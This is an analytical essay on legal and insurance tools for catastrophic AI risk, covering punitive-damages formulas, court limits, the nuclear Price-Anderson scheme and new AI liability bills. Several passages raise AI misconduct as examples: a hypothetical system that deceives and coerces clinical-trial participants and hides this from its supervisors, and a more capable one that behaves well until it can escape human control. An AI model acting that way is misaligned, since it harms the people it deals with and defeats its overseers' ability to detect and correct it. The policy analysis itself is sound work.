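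The company's executives would die too, which gives them a reason for caution that has nothing to do with money. Weil grants this, but thinks they would still take into account far less than the full loss of eight billion lives and all later generations. A tort court might also count less than the full loss. Damages for a wrongful death generally cover what the survivors lost, such as income and companionship, and leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. After extinction there would be no survivors, so by that measure the loss would be zero. Weil thinks the law should change on this point anyway.

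### What Weil would change

Weil's main idea is to make the company pay earlier, through punitive damages when one of its systems causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) combines these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

The proposal would impose strict liability by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. Weil's example is a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, a court might ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should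 have released the model.

The insurance requirement would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it at an affordable price or investors agreed to set aside enough capital. Weil wants this partly because some developers do not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the threat of a distant lawsuit will not deter them. Insurers have a reason to judge the danger accurately, since they lose their own money if they underestimate it.

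Insurance cannot cover the largest harms, however. Weil understands that current policies stop at around $10 billion, which covers a thousand deaths at $10 million per life. His paper assumes that companies might insure harms of up to $1 trillion, though he calls that figure an open question. Insurers normally want a loss with a known maximum and a probability they can estimate, and existential harm meets neither of these criteria, which both appear in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls such risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable".

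Punitive damages would cover the part of the risk that nobody can insure. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

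### Working the formula

For the general case, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, such as the $80 billion above. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that a company can pay for. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

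Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, so N is $80 million, and it causes two accidents that each do $1 million of harm. The accident in which it deceives its supervisors has an elasticity of 1, and the one in which it sends out wrong bills has an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. The victims of the deception receive $80 million × ½ × 1/0.6, or about $67 million, and the victims of the billing error receive about $13 million. The awards add up to N, and most of the money goes to the victims of the accident that resembles a catastrophe.

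The formula is harder to apply when the smaller accident was itself unlikely. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but then describes estimating it as working out how much harm the system actually did. In the example of the one-in-a-million extinction risk, N is $80 billion. Suppose the only possible smaller accident had a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 million of harm. If the court counts actual harm, CP and CT are both $10 million and the award is $80 billion. But because the accident happens only one time in a hundred, the company expects to pay $800 million when it decides whether to release the model, a hundredth of the $80 billion risk it is imposing.

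If the court counts expected harm, CT is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000. CP is then a hundred times CT, the award is $8 trillion, and the company expects to pay the full $80 billion. Only this version achieves Weil's stated aim that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. His clinical-trial example uses the lower figure, which is right only if an accident of that kind was almost certain to happen.

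The company could not pay $8 trillion, which is eight times what it has. If the chance of a smaller accident stays at 1 per cent, the award varies with the extinction risk as follows.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Award needed after the smaller accident |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $80 billion | $8 trillion |
| One in ten million | $8 billion | $800 billion |
| One in a billion | $80 million | $8 billion |

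A company worth $1 trillion could pay the full charge only if the risk was below about one in eight million. Weil expresses the same limit as a ratio. If there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can insure. He generously assumes that a company could insure $1 trillion. The harm from extinction is valued at 80,000 times that, so punitive damages could cover it only if there were at least 80,000 smaller accidents for every extinction.

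An award that the company cannot pay in full would still do some good. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected cost of $10 billion, which is an eighth of the $80 billion expected cost of the full award and ten thousand times the $1 million the company faces today. But the company may not be rewarded for reducing the risk. If it cut the extinction risk by 80 per cent, the award would fall from $8 trillion to $1.6 trillion, which would still bankrupt it.

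This is a serious limit, because many of the people who worry about extinction think the risk is far greater than one in eight million. Amodei's 25 per cent covers AI as a whole and includes disasters short of extinction. If a single release had a thousandth of that chance of causing extinction, its risk would be one in 4,000, or 2,000 times the highest risk for which the company could pay the full charge. A proposal reported by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, in proportion to how risky each is. Four companies worth $1 trillion each could then pay $4 trillion together, half of what the one-in-a-million case requires.

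### State Farm, Philip Morris and the Constitution

American courts normally award punitive damages only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which a victim of an AI accident usually could not prove. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, as Weil proposes, but they would still be bound by the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which the Supreme Court has read as a limit on the size of punitive awards.

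In BMW v. Gore (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car BMW had secretly repainted, because his loss was only $4,000. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. State Farm v. Campbell (2003) made the comparison with harm much stricter. The insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, Curtis Campbell, which exposed him to a verdict far above his policy limit. A Utah jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge set compensation at $1 million. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional. Utah's courts then cut it to about $9 million.

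The ratio of punitive damages to actual harm in Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 to 1. On $10 million of actual harm, the ratio is 800 to 1 for the $8 billion award and 800,000 to 1 for the $8 trillion award. At 9 to 1, the jury could add at most $90 million. If the accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected cost of those punitive damages to the company is $900,000, about as much as the $1 million it has at stake without them.

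Lawyers take the limit seriously. When a federal jury recently awarded a dismissed employee $5 million in punitive damages on top of $75,000, a ratio of 67 to 1, Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When does $5,000,000 not equal $5,000,000?* (2026) predicted that the award "will never last". There are exceptions for cases where the compensation is small or the harm is hard to value. Weil would need the exception for harm that is hard to value. Klass's *Punitive Damages and Valuing Harm* finds that lower courts apply the small-compensation exception properly but tend to keep to single-digit ratios in cases that call for the other.

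Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) is a worse obstacle than the ratio. The widow of a smoker had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the company's lawyers argued that the jury was punishing it for harming other smokers too. The Supreme Court held, by five to four, that a jury may consider harm to others when it decides how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm. (The Oregon Supreme Court later upheld the award on a ground of state law, so Philip Morris had to pay anyway.)

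Almost all of N is harm to people who are not plaintiffs. The Court lets juries consider harm that the defendant could have caused but did not, but in Williams it limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to $10 of expected harm to each plaintiff, so all hundred participants in the clinical trial could together claim $1,000.

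Weil's formula meets one concern behind the Court's rule. Stier, in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards*, explains that each plaintiff may receive only a personal share of the punishment, because otherwise a company would pay for the same conduct each time another victim sued. Weil divides N among the plaintiffs, so the company would pay for it once. Weil also points out that some precedents support high ratios, and that his proposal fits the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little. Calandrillo (2012) makes a broader economic case, finding no justification for requiring morally reprehensible conduct and calling the Court's line of ten times actual damages arbitrary. These are good reasons for the Supreme Court to change its mind, but a trial judge has to follow Williams.

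A legislature might avoid this problem by making the charge a civil penalty. The rule in Williams bars private plaintiffs from collecting punitive damages for strangers' injuries, but a state may punish a company on behalf of the public. A statute containing the formula would give companies the fair notice that due process requires. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the test is whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the offence, and a court could reasonably count the danger to the public as part of the offence. Weil's suggestion to send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund goes some way in this direction. A civil penalty would be closer to a fine than to tort damages, and a state would have to bring the case.

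### Asking a jury for a one-in-a-billion estimate

Weil would have experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances were one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, that one would add one in a billion to the total risk. The total would be a minimum, since the experts' list might be incomplete. The jury would then choose a figure that a reasonable person in the company's position could have reached when it trained or released the model.

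Nobody can measure probabilities this small by testing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials would take three million independent trials without a failure, and no one can run that many realistic trials of a takeover. The estimates would therefore rest on judgment, and a small disagreement about the odds would greatly change the award. Experts who put the odds at one in a billion and one in ten million would be asking the jury for $8 billion and $800 billion respectively.

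Weil replies that every AI policy depends on some estimate of the danger, even an unwritten one, and that a regulator has to make that estimate earlier and with less information than a jury, which knows how the system failed. He also thinks juries do not need to be accurate, as long as they do not consistently err in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

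The point about regulators is right, but the argument about averages works only for a company that can pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion, and nine juries in ten award nothing while the tenth awards $80 billion. A company worth $1 trillion expects to pay $8 billion, the correct amount. A company worth $20 billion can pay only a quarter of the large award, so it expects to pay $2 billion. Very large punitive awards are erratic in practice. McMichael (2022) found that their amounts are about as predictable as deaths in catastrophic floods, and proposes limiting punitive damages to three times compensation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that companies facing such unpredictable awards might find hiring good lawyers a more reliable investment than improving safety.

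A simpler formula would leave less to the jury. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed punitive damages that multiply with each danger sign from a checklist that is present in an accident. Weil considers that formula arbitrary because the signs are matters of degree and are unlikely to be equally important. He would accept a statutory formula whose terms a jury could estimate, but he does not think anyone has devised one yet.

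### Preventing only the small accident

If a company pays for extinction risk only after a smaller accident, it has a reason to prevent the smaller accident and ignore the extinction risk. Weil designed the formula to remove that incentive. The company with a one-in-a-billion extinction risk and a 1 per cent chance of the smaller accident expects to pay $80 million in punitive damages. Suppose a cheap patch halves the chance of the smaller accident but leaves the extinction risk unchanged. The expected compensable harm, CT, also halves, so the award doubles from $8 billion to $16 billion and the company still expects to pay $80 million in punitive damages.

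This answer works only if the court counts expected harm. If the court counts actual harm, the award stays at $80 million whatever the odds were, and the patch cuts the company's expected payment from $800,000 to $400,000. The answer also fails when the company cannot pay. At a one-in-a-million extinction risk, the patch would raise the award from $8 trillion to $16 trillion, but the company would lose its $1 trillion either way, so its expected cost would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. A judge would also have to explain to a jury why a company that made accidents rarer should pay twice as much for the one that happened.

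Weil concedes that a company that prevented every compensable accident would owe no punitive damages, no matter how dangerous its model remained. A company could also reduce its exposure to punitive damages by settling quickly with victims, although a victim who knew what a jury might award would ask for a large settlement.

### Disasters that give no warning

The proposal relies on smaller accidents happening first, and Weil accepts that it works badly if they are unlikely. He writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the country may then need a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers must get approval before releasing a model.

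Events in 2026 suggest that failures of some kind are common. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers are looking into tens of thousands of cases in which the two companies' models or other frontier models behaved in ways that an outside evaluator would find problematic. If an accident is nearly certain, the expected harm and the actual harm are about the same, and the award for a one-in-a-million risk falls from $8 trillion to roughly $80 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay.

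Few of these incidents injure anyone, though, and the punitive damages Weil proposes require a plaintiff with a compensable loss. Hugging Face had such a loss and chose not to sue. Other catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller harms that anyone could sue over. If a model helped somebody make a dangerous virus, the earlier failed attempts might harm nobody.

The most dangerous AI systems could also give the fewest warnings. The system in Weil's clinical-trial example revealed itself while pursuing a minor goal, but he points out that one with a better understanding of its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Punitive damages would then reach only developers whose systems misbehaved early. Trout's alternative would charge developers without waiting for an accident. They would pay the government a fee before each large training run, based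 on a survey of experts about the risk.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In 2024 Weil's proposal became part of a debate about how much AI policy should rely on tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see tort law as useful but secondary. They would prefer regulation if they had to choose, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation exists, and afterwards to give companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

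Besides the size of the harm, they worry about the slowness of courts, since most cases settle before a judge can make new law, and about injured people never learning that an AI system was involved. They also fear a "winner's curse", in which the threat of liability restrains companies that believe their models are dangerous, so the ones that press ahead will tend to be those that underestimate the risk. They think strict liability could discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does to strangers while collecting only part of the benefit.

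Weil answered in August 2024. He agreed that courts are too slow to create his system and said that legislators should do it, so that companies know the rules before the first accident. His proposal therefore doesn't support the view that existing law is enough. He expects the insurance requirement to deal with the winner's curse, because an overconfident developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer. He thinks the government should pay for the benefits of innovation directly, through grants and prizes, rather than by excusing companies from liability for the harm they cause.

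His strongest argument is that a company that pays for every accident, even when it was careful, has a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires. Regulators can require only precautions that already exist, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He also lists harms that tort law would not cover at all, such as election interference, or a release of model weights that helps rivals catch up and leads a third company to be less careful.

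The newest major reply is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by one of the three, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. He defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability and rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot reach the decision to release a model. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would excuse a developer because it could not have predicted what its model did. He found no developer that had tried this defence in such a case; they all say they took reasonable precautions.

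He also relies on Shavell's finding that strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion faces a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1 per cent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 per cent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 per cent. Under strict liability, the $10 million option is cheapest, at $60 million including the company's expected loss. Under negligence, the company would choose the $50 million option if a court accepted it as reasonable care.

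Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives a significant incentive to choose the $200 million option, which is best for society, but his numbers do not support this. If the court demanded that option, the company would do better to spend $10 million and risk losing its $5 billion. Negligence is an improvement only when the standard of care costs less than the company stands to lose by ignoring it. Weil's punitive damages are meant to raise the amount at stake by adding the cost of smaller accidents. A legislature could combine the two ideas by imposing Weil's punitive damages only on developers that failed to take reasonable care. A company would then have a reason to be careful even if the award would ruin it.

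Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that tort law discourages companies from finding out how dangerous their models are. Plaintiffs can use an internal study that reveals a risk as evidence, and it may lead to punitive damages. Weil's system could make this worse, because the size of the award would depend on estimates based partly on the company's own tests. Weil would also count what the company should have known, but a jury would struggle to determine what a study would have found if nobody carried it out. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts must have the power to make sure that developers investigate. Weil's insurance requirement would also need a regulator to estimate, before release, the greatest harm that a model could do. They disagree about whether an insurer or an official should then decide if the company may release the model.

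## Nuclear power's mix of licences, insurance and capped liability

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear reactor and requires its owner to carry liability insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the owner's liability for an accident. People who want compulsory insurance for AI often cite this system because Congress designed it for an industry whose worst accident would cost more than any company could pay.

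Utilities would not build reactors without a law limiting their liability. Insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, and a government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress promised $500 million of federal money on top of the insurance and capped liability at the total of $560 million. By 1982, payments from the industry had replaced the federal money.

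### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures. Each site must have $500 million of private insurance. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it, and a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for it in 2025. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This provides up to about $15 billion more.

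The industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5 per cent surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress has committed itself to considering further relief above the cap, but the Act does not specify a source of funds, and a later Congress could decline to provide any. Reactor owners pay their shares at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of the worst accident might wait more than six years for the full amount. At $10 million per life, the cap equals the value of 1,630 lives.

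The Act channels liability to the reactor's owner. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a leak, the owner's cover pays the victims and the supplier does not. Victims therefore don't have to work out which of a dozen companies to sue, and suppliers don't each have to buy nuclear insurance. AI has no such rule. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish whether the developer of a rogue agent or the business using it should pay.

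After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must also give up most of its defences, including the argument that it took reasonable care. This is close to strict liability, but victims still have to prove that the radiation harmed them. The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and it decided that Three Mile Island, the worst in American history, did not.

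### Three Mile Island and the inspectors

That accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available, and by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters were ready to advance them living expenses. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. But in 1996 a federal judge rejected test cases brought by residents who blamed the accident for their cancers, because they could not show that they had received enough radiation.

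Insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, which showed that the system can compensate people quickly for a fairly small accident. No American accident has ever exhausted the first layer, so the shared payments, the cap and Congress's promise remain untested.

The accident led the utilities to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, because every owner would pay for any owner's disaster and the public would blame them all. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO took the warnings that the utility had ignored to the utility's board, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs. After the accident, the NRC also began requiring $1.06 billion of insurance per site for cleaning up the plant itself. The only company that sells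 this insurance is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and it requires its members to belong to INPO.

The liability insurers send their own engineers and charge more for sites that do badly. Their risk estimates have sometimes been better than the government's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. The government's best-known study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' estimate more accurate. That estimate fit the reactors of the 1970s, but it would now imply a meltdown in the United States about every four years, and there has been none since 1979.

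The insurers could not replace the NRC, though. They lose the same $500 million whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so they have little financial reason to demand a precaution that prevents only the larger one. They also cannot order a reactor to shut down. INPO's power depended on the NRC too, since a utility that ignored INPO could expect the government to step in.

The NRC is now weaker. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation, found that more than 400 people had left since President Trump took office, with especially heavy losses in the reactor safety teams. Trump fired a commissioner in June 2025, and an administration lawyer told officials that summer to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Anyone copying the nuclear model for AI would have to decide how much of it would work without an independent regulator.

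### Trout's version for AI

The most detailed attempt to copy this model for AI comes from Cristian Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute would define these events by the money lost, the type of failure, the kind of threat or the target, such as a power grid. A small accident could also trigger the rule if it injured somebody and could easily have been catastrophic.

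Developers would have to insure this liability. Trout expects insurers to inspect the developers they cover, since there are no records of past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium. Insurers in competitive markets often neglect this work, because a rival can copy their safety advice or win their customers by asking fewer questions. Cover for AI catastrophes would probably come from one pool, as nuclear cover does, so the pool would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout says insurance would not fully replace regulation.

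By December 2025 Trout had specified the insurance mandate that would do this best. It would cover only named catastrophic risks at the few frontier companies, with policies of about $2 billion or more. It would forbid captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a company that insures itself has no outside insurer to inspect it. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry run a joint pool if the developers refused.

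Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of an AI developer's liability for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit, whereas a reactor's owner pays about 0.2 per cent. He expects that nobody would sell cover above about $500 million without government pressure. His first paper suggested that a cap on liability need not go much above $200 billion, so a $2 billion policy would cover 1 per cent of it. The insurer would still have a reason to inspect the developer, but most of the money for victims would have to come from the developer or from taxpayers.

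### Charging for the risk the state bears

After a large enough disaster, the government pays whether or not it has promised to. Asked in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) whether AI would need federal insurance as nuclear power does, Altman said that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", though he did not want it to write OpenAI's insurance policies. PC Gamer reported that he later wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. The two statements are compatible, since a government can let a company fail and still have to help the people the company injured.

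The fee on large training runs proposed in Trout's second paper would make developers pay for this protection in advance. The old federal nuclear scheme based its fee on a reactor's power output, so careful and careless owners of same-sized reactors paid the same amount. Trout would base the fee on the danger instead. An agency would estimate the cost of various disasters and take their probabilities from the experts' yearly survey, and the fee would rise with the computing power used.

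Developers know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from understating the risk. Trout proposes scoring the survey with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose the survey asks whether a type of training run has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Each expert answers and predicts how many others will say yes. If 30 per cent say yes when the group had predicted 15 per cent, those who said yes earn a bonus because their answer was more common than predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more widespread than others do, so an honest answer usually earns the most as long as most of the others are honest. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the agency could leave out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

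The method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so the fee will reflect any mistake the experts share. Trout concedes that the method needs more testing.

Some of the money would return to the industry through a matching formula that favours research with many backers. The government would add up the square roots of the companies' contributions and square the result to get the project's total budget. One company giving $4 million would attract no extra money. Four companies giving $1 million each would produce a budget of $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. The formula suits safety research because each company would rather let its rivals fund it.

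Trout recognises that for human extinction the scheme is a tax and insures nobody. Under the earlier valuation, a developer would pay $80 billion for each training run that carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A developer that could not pay could not train its model, so at high levels of risk the fee would work like a refused licence. But the experts, like Weil's juries, would be guessing at probabilities that nobody can measure.

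### How far a model resembles a reactor

Reactors are large, fixed and few, and all the commercial ones in the United States belong to two basic types. Inspectors can visit every one, and a fault in one is a useful warning about the rest. An AI model is a file that can be stolen, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Once a company publishes the file, no operator controls it. Channelling liability to the developer would then mean holding it responsible for whatever strangers did with their copies. That might be a good reason not to publish a dangerous model, but it would be a strange use of a rule written for power stations.

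*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) still calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel. Critics object that nuclear weapons have central control and physical constraints which AI lacks, and the paper replies that its comparison is with civilian power. That reply is incomplete, because the objection about physical constraints applies to power stations too. The comparison works better for training frontier models than for using them. Training takes enormous data centres and only a handful of companies can afford it, so an insurer or an agency could find them all.

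Nuclear accidents are also easier to identify than AI incidents, because instruments can measure radiation outside the plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much insurance cover each level of severity requires. For example, a hospital's computers might fail because of a combination of an AI agent, a careless administrator and old software.

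The shared payments would be hard to reproduce as well. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each. To raise $200 billion, they would have to contribute $40 billion each. A disaster might also stop all of them from earning revenue. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and a government frightened by one AI model might well shut down competing models too.

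Pricing is the hardest problem. Insurers have coped quite well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, such as large cyberattacks, and badly with those they had not foreseen. Before September 2001 they commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. AI Frontiers suggests adapting part of the federal terrorism insurance programme that followed, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks every year. That would help with foreseeable AI disasters. Trout's fallback is to base premiums on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Such premiums would not reward careful developers, but they would discourage rapid expansion, and he thinks companies are expanding too fast.

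### Whether a cap subsidises danger

Critics of Price-Anderson say the cap spares reactor owners part of the cost of the worst accidents and so makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Fukushima did more than $90 billion of damage. If three reactors at one American site failed in the same way, the cap would be $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money without years of litigation. Trout adds that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays, so a legal cap above the company's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, leaves victims better off. Japan's experience partly supports this. Its law set no limit on the liability of Fukushima's owner, Tepco, but the company could not pay and the government had to take control of it.

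The reply is weaker for AI, because Google could pay more than $200 billion. A cap at that level would protect it from damages it could afford. At $10 million per life, it would owe nothing more for deaths beyond the first 20,000. Trout thinks a higher cap would buy little extra care, but offers no evidence for this. He also says that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but an insurer's loss depends on the limit in its policy, and a law can require a $2 billion policy while leaving the developer liable for the rest. Germany made its reactor owners liable without limit and required them to show that they could pay €2.5 billion.

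### What insurers cover in 2026

Ordinary business insurers are moving away from covering AI. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. The other two each remove part of that coverage. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

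By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, finds that state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes actual use as limited so far. Customers may resist exclusions, because according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if they imposed them. Most policies still neither include nor exclude AI, so courts may have to decide what they cover.

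Insurers fear many claims at once more than a single large one. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims arising from one provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The nuclear pool doesn't face this problem, because a meltdown at one plant doesn't cause meltdowns at plants in other states.

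Frontier developers can buy very little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than the $500 million a nuclear reactor must carry. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for AI errors with a limit of $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

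Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses like the terrorism programme, under which the government shares insurers' largest losses. His aim is to speed up the use of AI, whereas Trout wants developers to pay for the danger they create. A backstop without a risk-based fee would serve Allen's aim but could undermine Trout's. For now, Allen notes, developers' contracts limit what they owe business customers, so those businesses bear much of the remaining loss and pass some of it on to consumers.

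## Bills and directives that rewrite product liability for AI

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive both apply product liability to AI, and both would restrict developers' ability to limit that liability by contract. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. EU member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026.

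### What makes a product defective

American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in the 1960s. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), a power tool threw a piece of wood at a man's head, and California's supreme court held that he had to prove that the tool had a defect that injured him, but not that the manufacturer had been careless.

A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what the maker intended. A design defect makes every unit dangerous. Courts often ask whether the maker could have avoided the injury with a reasonable alternative design, such as a guard over a blade. A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn about a danger it should have foreseen. Since the tests for design and warnings depend on what was reasonable, strict liability for these defects is often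 close to negligence in practice.

AI models have design and warning problems like any machine, but American courts have long doubted whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law defines a product as a tangible thing but says other things can qualify if people sell and use them in a similar way. Courts have treated inaccurate aeronautical charts as products after plane crashes. In Winter, the judges refused to treat the mushroom encyclopedia as a product but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

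Companies also supply most AI as an online service, and McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, notes that software sold that way has typically faced less liability than products. Even where a judge allows product claims over an app's design, as in the Character.AI case, UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot may have no fixed design for a court to judge, because it can be safe at launch and become harmful later.

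### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would define every AI system as a product, ending the doubt about whether AI software counts as one. Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court for compensation or an injunction. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amount.

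It is unclear whether a company could sue. The bill defines a claimant to include corporations, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause that creates the right to sue does not list companies. Hugging Face would have to persuade a judge that Congress left companies out of that clause by mistake.

A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care in designing the system caused the harm. The claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The definition of design covers the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a developer could not argue that an ability that emerged during training was not part of its design. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

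A developer could also be liable for failing to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings. It would not have to warn about dangers that are obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a child.

The developer would also be liable if its system did not meet an express warranty, which the bill defines as almost any material promise or factual statement about the product. Claimants would not have to show that they bought the product or relied on the promise. A bystander could therefore sue if a developer published a claim that its model refuses to help with weapons, but the model did help and the bystander got hurt. This goes further than the FTC's power over deception, though a company could still avoid this liability by promising less.

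The last ground is strict liability, which applies when a developer sells or distributes a system that is "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

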